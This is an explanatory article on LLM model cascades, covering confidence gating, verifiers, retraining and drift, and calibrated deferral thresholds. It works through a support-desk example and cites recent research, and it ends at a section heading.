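# Model cascades with a stronger verifier: how they behave over time and under retraining

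## How a cascade with a verifier works, and what retraining changes

A model cascade is a chain of machine-learning models, ordered from cheap to expensive, in which the cheap model answers most inputs and the expensive one handles those where the cheap model's answer looks doubtful. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used a cascade in their 2001 face detector, whose fast early stages discard most of an image so that the slower stages examine only what is left. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, the appeal of a cascade is lower cost. GPT-5.4 costs roughly ten times as much per unit of text as the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, according to Burleigh's *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026).

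Suppose a shop puts such a pair on its support desk. The small model, from here on the weak model, answers "Where is my parcel?" correctly almost every time but does much worse on whether a customer may return sale goods bought with a gift card. The shop would like to pay the weak model's price for the parcel questions and the large model's price for the gift-card ones, but nobody sorts the queries beforehand, so the system has to judge from the weak model's answer whether to keep it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), calls this kind of system a cascade and distinguishes it from a router, which picks a model from the query alone. A cascade defers a query when it passes it to the stronger model, and its deferral rate is the share of queries it defers.

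### Two designs

In a confidence-gated cascade, the weak model gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be right, and the system defers the query to the stronger model if the score falls below a threshold. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a moderation system that works this way. A classifier with 147 million parameters labels chatbot prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and a model with 8 billion parameters handles the uncertain cases. At a threshold of 0.95, the large model received 43% of the prompts and 35% of the responses in a multilingual test set. On prompts, the cascade reached an F1 score of 77.4 out of 100, compared with 66.2 for the classifier alone and 85.8 for the large model alone (F1 combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flagged items that were unsafe). These are the developers' own figures. The cascade and the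 large model return the same verdict on every deferred prompt, so the 8.4-point gap between them comes entirely from prompts that the classifier kept because its confidence was high.

The characteristic weakness of this design is that confident errors never reach the stronger model, so improving that model does not help catch them. Gates that use a signal other than confidence have the same weakness. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report on video moderation at TikTok, where a first stage compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones and drops 97.5% of the traffic before the large model runs. They acknowledge that this risks missing violations. They also drew their 50,000 evaluation videos from those the first stage had let through, so their offline scores cannot count violations that stage dropped. Moslem and Kelleher also describe AutoMix, in which the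 weak model checks its own answer in a second step, and FrugalGPT, in which a small separate model scores the answer.

A gate needs the weak model's wrong answers to get lower confidence numbers than its right ones. This is different from calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A weak model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Burleigh tested cascades on 2,100 judgments of pupils' mathematical reasoning at Khan Academy, an online school. He asked three small models for the probability that their own judgment was correct, and simulated a cascade at every threshold. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weak model, the cascade agreed with human markers nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6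 did alone (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.802 against 0.819) at 76% lower cost. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to giving every answer the same confidence. It used only three distinct values, nearly always close to certainty, and no threshold closed its accuracy gap.

In a verify-all cascade, a stronger model, called the verifier, reads every query with the weak model's answer and accepts or rejects that answer, regardless of the weak model's confidence. If the verifier rejects it, a corrector, often the same model as the verifier, writes a replacement. The verifier therefore checks every wrong answer, but it accepts some of them. Running the verifier on every query also raises the cost per query. The cascade saves money over having the corrector answer every query only because a verdict is shorter than an answer, or because the verifier is cheaper than the corrector.

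*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives the usual reason for wrong acceptances, which is that a verifier from the same model family as the weak model, or with similar training data, reliably misses certain types of error that the weak model tends to make. If the verifier never catches a type of error, more checks of the same kind do not help.

In a verify-all cascade, the stronger model reads the confident errors that a gate would let through, but how many it catches depends on the pair of models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a small classifier that grades texts against a list of criteria, with three language models doing the same job. On the errors where Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer; if the errors were independent, about 50% would have.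 *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found less overlap on a different benchmark, where GPT-6 shared 15 of Jev's 75 errors, but that count covers all errors, not just the confident ones that a gate lets through. In both studies, the stronger model graded the material afresh. A verifier that sees the weak model's answer and reasoning may be easier or harder to mislead.

### The quantities, and an example

A few rates describe a verify-all cascade. The notation for the first two follows *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026).

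- The weak-model error *q* is the share of all queries that the weak model answers wrongly.
- The miss rate *β* is the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts.
- The false-rejection rate *f* is the share of the weak model's correct answers that the verifier rejects.
- The corrector's error *c* is the share of the queries sent to the corrector that it answers wrongly.

Suppose the support desk handles 1,000 queries in a day, with *q* = 0.30, *β* = 0.40, *f* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.05. The miss rate is within the range Rajput and colleagues measured, which ran from about 0.05 to 0.55 depending on the pair of models and the task. The weak model gets 700 queries right and 300 wrong, and the verifier sorts them as follows.

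| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Weak model wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The corrector receives 250 queries and gets 12.5 of them wrong on average. Customers therefore receive 120 + 12.5 = 132.5 wrong answers, a delivered error of 13.25%. In symbols, with *d* for the deferral rate:

*d* = *q*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *q*)*f* = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25

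delivered error = *qβ* + *cd* = 0.12 + 0.0125 = 0.1325

The cascade cuts the weak model's 30% error rate by more than half. Nine in ten of the remaining errors are mistakes the verifier failed to catch, so even a perfect corrector would leave an error rate of 12%.

The shop cannot measure most of these numbers directly. To know *q*, *β* or the delivered error, it needs someone other than the verifier to say which answers were right. It can observe the verifier's behaviour without further expense, but an error rate computed from that is only an apparent error. Rajput and colleagues compute one by running the verifier again on the answers that customers received and counting the rejections. If the verifier is consistent, it again accepts the 750 answers it accepted before, including the 120 wrong ones, so it can reject only the corrector's 250 replacements. Suppose it judges these with the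 same miss rate and false-rejection rate as before. It then rejects 7.5 of the 12.5 wrong replacements and about 24 of the correct ones, so the apparent error is 3.1%, while the delivered error is 13.25%. Most of these rejected answers are correct. If the verifier and corrector are the same model, it may well approve nearly all of its own replacements, and the apparent error would then be close to zero.

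The same table also works for a confidence-gated cascade if "confident" and "unsure" replace "accepts" and "rejects". The 120 are then errors the weak model was confident about, and delivered error is calculated the same way. But a confidence-gated cascade has no verifier and therefore no *β*, so the 120 depend only on the weak model and the threshold. To reduce them, the shop must raise the threshold or improve the weak model's confidence numbers. In the verify-all cascade, it can instead buy a verifier with a lower miss rate.

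### One round of retraining

Each deferral costs money and yields a stronger model's answer to a query that was probably hard for the weak model, which makes these answers attractive as training data. Training a small model on a large one's outputs, so that it approximates the large model at lower cost, is called knowledge distillation. In ordinary distillation someone chooses the training queries beforehand, whereas in a retrained cascade they depend largely on which queries the cascade deferred. Papers usually call the weak model the student and the stronger model the teacher.

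A round in a verify-all cascade runs like this:

1. The weak model answers a fresh batch of queries.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each answer.
3. The corrector writes a new answer to each rejected query.
4. The operator assembles a training set. Under corrective retraining it contains only the rejected queries, each with the corrector's answer. Under self-training it also contains the accepted queries, each with the weak model's own answer, as if the verifier's acceptance had proved it correct.
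5. The operator trains the weak model on this set and puts the new version to work on the next batch.

In step 5, the operator can either continue training the current version or retrain the original model on everything collected so far. Rajput and colleagues retrain the original model in their main runs, to separate the effect of the data from the effects of training order.

The day's 1,000 queries give these two training sets:

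| | Corrective retraining | Self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 250 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 12.5 (5%) | 132.5 (13.25%) |
| The 120 errors that the verifier missed | absent | present, labelled as correct |
| The 630 correct answers that it accepted | absent | present |

Corrective retraining has the cleaner labels, but its 250 examples include none of the 120 missed errors, which do most of the harm. Training on these examples may still fix some of the missed errors if the weak model gets better in general. The weak model was also wrong on 180 of the 250 examples (72%), compared with 30% of ordinary traffic, so the training set contains hardly any of the easy questions that make up most of that traffic.

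Self-training includes every query, but the 120 that the verifier missed are labeled with wrong answers. The share of wrong labels equals the delivered error because the training set is the list of answers that customers received. The 630 correct answers keep the easy questions in the training set, which may protect the weak model from forgetting them.

In a confidence-gated cascade, the large model answers only the queries on which the weak model was unsure, so corrective retraining omits every confident answer, right or wrong. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, built an early system of this kind to classify text such as film reviews and forum posts. It combined a simple statistical classifier, a language model of 110 million parameters and GPT-3.5 Turbo. At first, every query goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The system treats its labels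 as the truth and updates the smaller models on them after every query. As the smaller models improve, they answer more of the queries themselves. The system also sends some queries straight to the large model at random, regardless of the smaller models' confidence, and this is the only way that a query they would get confidently wrong can enter the training data. The probability of sending a query this way shrinks as the stream goes on. Self-training would fill the gap in the data by adding the confident answers as labels, but this would add the confident errors too.

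Retraining can also invalidate the deferral rule. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a careful version of how operators set a threshold. They run both models on a small labelled sample of the actual workload, simulate the cascade at a series of thresholds, and compare its correctness with the stronger model's, item by item. If no threshold passes this comparison, they defer everything to the stronger model. The result applies to those two models. After the operator retrains the weak model, a confidence of 0.9 may correspond to a different accuracy than before, and even a deferral rule that was provably optimal for the old pair may not suit the new one.

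### Drift, feedback loops and inherited errors

Concerns about retrained cascades often combine three separate problems. A system can have any one of them without the others, and evidence that settles whether it has one does not settle whether it has the rest.

Drift is any change over time in delivered error, deferral rate or calibration, whatever the cause, and it can happen without retraining. The support desk drifts if the shop starts selling abroad and customers begin to ask about customs duty, or if the verifier's provider replaces it with a new version. The weak model can also cause drift. Suppose its errors become more plausible, so that the miss rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and nothing else in the example changes. The verifier now accepts 180 wrong answers instead of 120, and delivered error rises from 13.25% to 18.95%. Deferrals fall from 250 to 190, and apparent error, on the same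 assumptions as before, falls from 3.1% to 2.2%. An operator who looked only at deferrals and apparent error would conclude that the cascade had become cheaper and more accurate.

Rajput and colleagues observed related drift in a real cascade, in which a 7-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems under corrective retraining. Over the rounds, the delivered error moved between 14% and 32%, while the apparent error stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, so the exact path deserves little weight, but the gap between the two error rates is too large to attribute to chance. In this case, the drift occurred mainly because the weak model itself got worse.

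A feedback loop is a cycle in which the weak model's current behaviour determines which examples it trains on next. Suppose the support model becomes confident about returns of sale goods. A confidence-gated cascade then stops deferring these questions, so it collects no new training examples about them. If the shop later changes its returns policy, the model keeps giving the old answer with the same confidence, and the cascade's own data contain nothing that would correct it. The system of Nie and colleagues has such a loop in its deferral rule as well as in its answers. The component that estimates whether a small model's answer is wrong also trains only on queries that reached the large model, so the system does not check its confidence on the queries it doesn't defer. A loop is harmless if the confident answers are right and stay right, because the shop then loses nothing by leaving them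 out of the training data. A loop can also be stable. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which treats the general case of language models that train partly on earlier models' output, concludes that a relatively small amount of real data is enough to keep the process stable.

An inherited error is an error that the weak model learns from the verifier or corrector by training on its output. Suppose the corrector wrongly answers that customers have 30 days to return sale goods, when the shop allows 14. At first, the weak model has low confidence on this question and defers it. After a few rounds of training on the corrector's answers, it confidently answers "30 days" itself. This can happen in a single round of ordinary distillation, without a loop or any later change. It need not raise the delivered error, because customers who asked about sale goods were already getting the corrector's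 wrong answer.

When two models give the same wrong answer, that does not show that one inherited the error from the other. The language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study repeated Jev's confident errors, but they and Jev may have made those errors independently, because their training data was similar or because the human labels followed conventions missing from the written criteria. To call an error inherited, one has to know that the weak model did not make it before the training and would not have started making it if trained on correct answers to the same queries.

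The three can also reinforce one another. In a verify-all cascade where one model serves as both verifier and corrector, the verifier is likely to accept an error that the weak model inherits, since the verifier would have given the same answer. The query then leaves the corrective training set and does not come back. In the sale-goods example, deferrals fall and the apparent error stays low, but the customers who used to get the wrong answer from the large model now get it from the small one.

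## Theory of a fixed cascade: when deferral works and when its guarantees lapse

If neither model in a cascade changes, the operator only has to choose which queries to defer. In the simplest version of this problem, a single classifier either answers a query or abstains, and each abstention has a fixed cost, such as the price of a few minutes of a person's time. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option.

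### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention incurs a loss of *r*, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the classifier's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving that answer has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Abstaining has a lower expected loss whenever *p* is below 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.2, the classifier should answer only if *p* is above 0.8. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which also derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires only determining whether *p* is above the threshold, so in this example it doesn't matter whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

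But the rule assumes that *p* is the true probability, and a model only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. At the support desk, that would mean a stricter threshold for returns than for parcel questions if the weak model's estimates are too high for returns.

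Chow's rule also requires a penalty for abstaining, which is often hard to choose. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) instead describes a selective classifier by two rates. Its coverage is the share of queries it answers, which in a cascade is one minus the deferral rate. Its selective risk is its error rate on those queries. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

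Suppose the support desk runs a confidence-gated cascade. The weak model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 queries, and the stronger model is wrong on 5% of any group of queries it receives. Four thresholds and the option of deferring everything might give these results:

| Queries kept | Wrong among them | Selective risk | Delivered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| 750 | 120 | 16% | 13.25% |
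| 500 | 40 | 8% | 6.5% |
| 300 | 12 | 4% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 0 | none | 5% |

If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, the selective risk would stay at 30% however few queries the weak model kept. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to pick a point on the risk-coverage curve. The operator can set a maximum risk and keep as many queries as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. The second suits an operator with a fixed budget for the stronger model.

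Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the first approach on an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy. They used the network's largest output probability as its confidence, which the method needs only for ranking the images. At a target risk of 1%, the method kept 78.6% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those. At a target of 5%, it kept 96%.

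A stricter aim is to keep only answers that cannot be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this for noise-free data, where some rule in a known family classifies everything correctly. The best strategy is to answer only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the family is finite, the share of queries this strategy rejects shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training data. Linear classifiers are an infinite family, and for some data distributions any strategy that never errs must reject every query. So a system generally has to accept some risk to keep a useful share of its queries.

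### Deferring to a model that also makes mistakes

In a cascade, a deferred query goes to a stronger model that may get it wrong. The expected loss from deferring is therefore the price of the call, *k*, plus the stronger model's probability of error, *c*. If *c* is 0.05 on every query and the operator considers a call 0.02 times as bad as a wrong answer, Chow's rule applies with *r* = *k* + *c* = 0.07, and the weak model should keep only answers that are at least 93% likely to be right.

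Usually the stronger model's error differs from query to query. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in a form that allows the cost to vary in this way. Substituting the cascade's cost into it gives:

defer if P(stronger model right) − P(weak model right) > *k*

Both probabilities are for the current query. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved this rule optimal for free calls, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended it to calls that have a cost.

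Mozannar and Sontag study learning to defer, in which a classifier is trained together with a rejector, the function that decides whether the classifier or an expert answers each query. The expert may be a person or another model. Each training example contains the query, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The loss counts the classifier's errors on the queries it answers and the expert's errors on the rest. A network cannot minimise this count directly, so Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers and reward the network for choosing it on examples that the expert gets right.

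Joint training matters most when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In the paper's illustration, the data fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Training it jointly with the rejector lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. With enough capacity and data, the classifier would not need to specialise in this way, and comparing its confidence with a separate estimate of the expert's accuracy would work as well as joint training.

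The trained rejector reflects the expert's errors at the time of training, so it becomes outdated if the provider replaces the expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts that change while the system is learning. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses no trained rejector. It computes a set of plausible answers for each query, accepts the classifier's answer if the set contains only one, and otherwise chooses an expert according to the mistakes each made on labelled examples. A new expert requires new labelled examples, but the classifier can stay unchanged.

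### When the weak model's confidence is not enough

Operators of language-model cascades mostly take both models as given, and Jitkrittum and colleagues analyse that case. The optimal deferral rule depends on both models, but a confidence gate uses only the weak model's confidence. Suppose the weak model has a 40% chance of being right on one query and a 60% chance on another, while the stronger model's chances are 20% and 99%. A gate that can defer only one query will defer the first, because the weak model is less likely to get it right, and will lose 20 percentage points of expected accuracy on that query. Deferring the second query instead would have gained 39 percentage points.

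Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a gate does as well as the optimal rule if the weak model's chance of being right ranks the queries in the same order as the gap between the two models. This condition holds when the stronger model has the same error rate on every query, as in the table above. The proof assumes that confidence equals the true chance of being right, so errors in the confidence scores are an additional problem. They also describe three situations in which the gate falls short even when confidence is accurate, and test each on image classifiers.

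The first case is a specialist stronger model. In one experiment, a network trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran in front of a larger network trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 4% or 2%, the gate deferred many pictures that the dog specialist was even less able to classify. A rule that compared both models' confidence deferred mainly dogs and was more accurate. When the larger network had seen all the pictures, the comparison added little. A support desk could have the same problem if its weak model knows the shop's policies and its large model has only general knowledge.

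Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. The experimenters gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another collection, CIFAR-100. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, but the weak model's confidence was low, so the gate sent the images to the strong model anyway. The equivalent at the support desk is a question on which the shop's own staff disagree. A better rule would not defer such a question to the second model.

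The third situation is distribution shift, where the queries a cascade receives in use differ from those in training. In the experiment, both models were trained on many examples of some classes and few of the rest, then tested on all classes equally often. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence did not reliably identify inputs from those classes. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), which examines cascades on corrupted inputs, notes that most earlier work had tested cascades only on clean data resembling the training data.

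Checking the stronger model's confidence would require calling it on every query, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a very small network to predict the gap between the two models from the weak model's output probabilities. This network outperformed the gate in all three situations, but training it requires labelled examples with outputs from both models, and it can overfit them. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, one version of the network did well on its own training data but failed on new images.

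### When a cascade is more accurate than its stronger model

In the support-desk table, keeping 300 queries gives a lower delivered error than sending everything to the stronger model. To see how this can happen, write the two accuracies side by side:

cascade = P(kept, weak right) + P(deferred, strong right)

strong alone = P(kept, strong right) + P(deferred, strong right)

The deferred queries cancel, and so do the kept queries that both models get right. What remains is the cascade's gain in accuracy over the stronger model:

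gain = P(kept, weak right, strong wrong) − P(kept, weak wrong, strong right)

Of the 300 queries it keeps out of 1,000, the weak model gets 12 wrong, and the stronger model would have got 15 wrong. Suppose they share 2 of these errors. The weak model is then right on 13 queries that the stronger one would have missed, and wrong on 10 that it would have answered correctly. The cascade therefore makes 3 fewer errors than the stronger model alone, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.7%. If the weak model instead keeps 750 queries and the two share 7.5 errors, it is right on 30 that the stronger model would have missed and wrong on 112.5 that the stronger model would have answered correctly, so the cascade's error rate is 8.25 percentage points higher than the stronger model's.

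A gain is possible only if the weak model is right on some queries that the stronger model gets wrong. If the weak model is also wrong on all 50 queries that the stronger model gets wrong, the first term is zero and no deferral rule can beat the stronger model. If the two models err independently, the weak model is right on 70% of those 50 queries, and a perfect rule would reduce the errors from 50 to 15. The overlap in errors determines only the largest possible gain. For a given set of kept queries, the gain is the stronger model's error count on that set minus the weak model's.

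Shared errors also make a cascade look better than it is when the stronger model is the benchmark. If the stronger model would have repeated nearly all of the weak model's confident errors, as the language models did with Jev's, letting the weak model answer those queries adds almost no errors relative to the benchmark, even though customers still receive the wrong answers.

The formula also holds for a verify-all cascade if "kept" is replaced with "accepted". Its first term then counts the cases where the verifier accepted a correct answer but would have answered wrongly itself. Such cases are plausible in tasks where checking is easier than solving.

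Most operators want savings more than a gain in accuracy. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) shows that a two-model cascade costs less than the stronger model alone if the share of queries the weak model keeps exceeds the ratio of its price to the stronger model's. At a tenfold price difference, the support desk must keep more than 10% of its queries to save money. Keeping 300 of its 1,000 queries saves 20% and keeping 750 saves 65%, but at 750 the delivered error is nearly three times as high.

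### Calibrating a threshold with a guarantee

The support-desk table assumed known error rates. In practice the operator estimates them from a labelled sample, and the threshold that looks best on that sample may do so by chance. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure that accounts for this. Its models are judges that compare two texts, and an answer counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators. The operator chooses a maximum error rate *α* for the answers the model keeps, and the maximum probability *δ* that their true error rate exceeds *α*.

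1. The operator collects a calibration set, a random sample of queries with human labels, and records the model's answer and confidence on each.
2. For a given threshold, the operator counts the answers at or above it and the errors among them.
3. From these counts the operator computes an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors, or fewer, would still occur with probability at least *δ*. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, so the bound is exact.
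4. The operator starts with the highest threshold and works down. At the first threshold whose bound exceeds *α*, the search stops, and the last one that passed goes into use.

With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of calibration set, the error rate among kept answers is then at most *α*. Here is how the search might go at the support desk with 500 labelled queries and both *α* and *δ* at 10%:

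| Threshold | Kept | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | passes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | passes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% | fails |

The shop uses a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error is still below 10%, but 25 errors in 300 is not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

Step 4 is fixed-sequence testing. Because the order is set in advance and the search ends at the first failure, the procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is too high, which happens with probability at most *δ*. Trying thresholds in any order and keeping the best would make it more likely that a bad threshold passes by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use a binary search, which requires dividing *δ* among the steps.

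Jung and colleagues extend the procedure to cascades. They calibrate each model on the examples that the earlier models deferred, and divide *δ* by the number of models. In a test on summaries of forum posts, they set a target of 90% agreement with humans and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. A cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 90.8% of the splits. GPT-4 alone met it in 42% with its threshold set at 0.9, as if its confidence were calibrated, and in 47.5% with the lowest threshold whose observed error was under 10%.

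The cascade judged only 55.7% of the comparisons. It abstained on the rest because even GPT-4's confidence was too low, and the guarantee does not cover those. A support desk that must answer every query would need a person to handle such cases, or would have no guarantee on them. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, which can stay under 10% even if the rate on gift card questions is 30%, as long as those questions are rare.

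Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It uses labelled calibration examples to build a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. In the cascade of Dou and colleagues, the weak model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and each option's score is one minus the share of answers that chose it. The set contains every option that scores at or below a threshold computed from the calibration examples. If the model picks A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. The cascade accepts A if the threshold is 0.5, because the set contains only A, but defers if the threshold is 0.8, because the set also contains B.

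Dou and colleagues prove that a cascade of two models accepts a wrong answer on at most 2*α* of all queries, where *α* is the chance that a model's set of candidate answers omits the correct one. The error rate among accepted answers can be higher. If *α* is 5% and the cascade accepts an answer on half the queries, up to 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong. They tested pairings of four model families with 18 benchmarks, and their method beat the best tuned threshold on most of them. The method requires a finite list of possible answers.

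### When the guarantee lapses

Jung and colleagues' proof assumes that the calibration examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the system's future queries. The conformal version needs only the slightly weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the calibration examples and the new query is equally likely. In both cases, the calibrated error rate depends on the queries, the weak model's answers and its confidence scores, so a change in any of these can invalidate the threshold.

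A change in the mix of queries can break the guarantee. Suppose that 80% of the queries above the shop's threshold concern parcels, with an error rate of 3%, and 20% concern returns, with an error rate of 20%. The selective risk is 6.4%. After Christmas, half of the queries above the threshold concern returns, and the risk rises to 11.5%, which exceeds the promised limit of 10% even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

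*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on deciding when a language-model classifier may act on an email, gives a limit on the effect of such a change. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is *ε*, an error bound of *α* becomes *α* + *ε*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. In the shop's example, *ε* is 0.30, so the bound rises from 10% to 40%. The actual risk rose far less, but the shop could not have known that without new labels.

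A threshold can still work after a shift. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on the outputs of some chatbots and tested them on the outputs of others, and the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of the splits. The shift was mild, since the judges stayed the same and all the comparisons came from one platform.

Retraining the weak model can break the guarantee even if every answer stays the same. Suppose all its confidence scores rise by 0.05. The threshold of 0.90 now keeps the 300 calibration queries that used to score above 0.85, the group that failed the test.

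Conformal guarantees can fail even without retraining. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained weights and the questions fixed. They varied only the temperature, which controls how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on its top answer, and the quantization, which is the precision of the stored numbers. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using conformal sets that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use. When the settings differed, that figure fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

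These figures show that the same model can lose its guarantee on the same questions. They don't indicate how much retraining would damage a cascade's threshold, because they concern answer sets and temperature rescales the scores directly. Doula and Mühlhäuser also found that the effect varied greatly between models and datasets, and that some mismatches made the sets contain the correct answer more often than promised. An operator therefore cannot apply a standard correction after each change.

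### What recalibration needs

Recalibration starts with a random sample of current queries, including ones that the cascade would not defer. The deferred queries alone cannot serve as the sample, even though they already have the stronger model's answers, because the guarantee is about the queries that are not deferred. The labels must come from a source independent of the cascade.

If only the weak model has changed, the operator can recalibrate by running the new version on the old calibration queries, provided the queries are still typical and the new version did not train on them. A model tends to be more accurate and more confident on its training examples than on new ones. Calibrating on training examples is an easy mistake to make with a retrained cascade, because every labelled query is also useful training data. If the answers are free text, someone must judge the new version's answers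 even when the queries are old.

The number of labels needed depends on the target. With *α* and *δ* both at 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 kept queries in the sample to pass, and with exactly 22, every answer must be right. Lowering *α* to 1% raises the minimum to 230. A cascade that keeps half its queries needs about twice as many labels in total.

Repeated recalibration adds to this. *ConformalGuard* treats each recalibration as a new procedure with its own chance of failure. If the shop recalibrates every month on an independent sample with *δ* = 10%, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds fails to meet its guarantee can be as high as 72%. To keep that chance at 10% for the whole year, the shop could divide *δ* by twelve, which would raise the minimum number of error-free answers from 22 to 46.

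Recent work tries to make thresholds more robust, but each method needs information that a cascade may not have. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) criticises fixed confidence measures for causing unreliable and unnecessary deferrals under shift, and calibrates the decision on labelled data instead. But conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability. Doula and Mühlhäuser test calibrating separately for each setting the model might run in and using the most conservative threshold. The guarantee then holds for every setting used in calibration, but these cannot include future versions of a retrained weak model.

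For lasting shifts, *ConformalGuard* recommends weighted, stratified or adaptive methods, and warns that monitoring can detect a shift but does not restore the guarantee. Weighting gives calibration examples more influence when their kind of query has become common. It would help the shop when returns questions become more frequent, but not when the returns policy changes and the old labels become wrong. Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, making it stricter after errors. This requires knowing whether the kept answers were right, but for those queries the cascade has only the weak model's own answer.

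## Theory and simulation of a retrained cascade

The guarantees for a fixed cascade no longer hold once the operator retrains the weak model. Theory can still be used to predict where repeated retraining leads, especially whether delivered error keeps falling or levels off above zero. Existing theories give different predictions, mostly because they make different assumptions about which labels the weak model learns from.

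### Convergence towards the stronger model

The most optimistic result is a theorem by Nie and colleagues, whose system updates small text classifiers on a large language model's labels as queries stream in. Each answer incurs a penalty equal to its prediction loss, which measures how far it is from the correct label, and each deferral incurs a fixed penalty. The system's regret after *T* queries is its total penalty minus that of the best fixed policy, which is the unchanging set of classifiers and deferral rules with the lowest total penalty on those queries. According to the theorem, the average regret per query tends to zero as the stream grows.

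They first prove this for a simpler system, in which each model answers a fixed share of the queries and none of them defers:

regret ≤ *M*²√*T*/2 + (√*T* − 1/2)*G*²

Here *M* is the largest distance between two settings of a model's parameters, and *G* is the steepest rate at which the cost changes with the parameters. If both equal 1, the regret is at most 14.5 after 100 queries, or 0.145 per query. After 10,000 queries it is at most 149.5, or 0.015 per query. For the cascade itself, they prove only that the average regret per query tends to zero, not how fast.

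The large model's labels are treated as correct, so a weak model that copies them perfectly has zero prediction loss, even on queries the large model gets wrong. Suppose the support desk's large model is wrong on 5% of queries, and after long training the cascade disagrees with it on 2%. The delivered error is then between 3% and 7%, depending on whether the disagreements remove errors or add them. The theorem concerns only the 2%. It guarantees that the cascade converges towards the large model, and it would hold even if that model were wrong on half the queries.

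The proof also relies on conditions that the real system doesn't meet. The cost must be a convex function of the parameters, which is true of the smallest classifier, a logistic regression, but not of the neural network above it. Each model must update on the cost of every query, which requires a label for each one, but the real system has labels only for queries that reach the large model. In the extension to cascades, each small model's loss settles at a single value, and the limiting rule compares that value with the cost of a deferral. This rule therefore defers either every query at that level or none, whereas the real system decides query by query.

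### Learning from stored strategies

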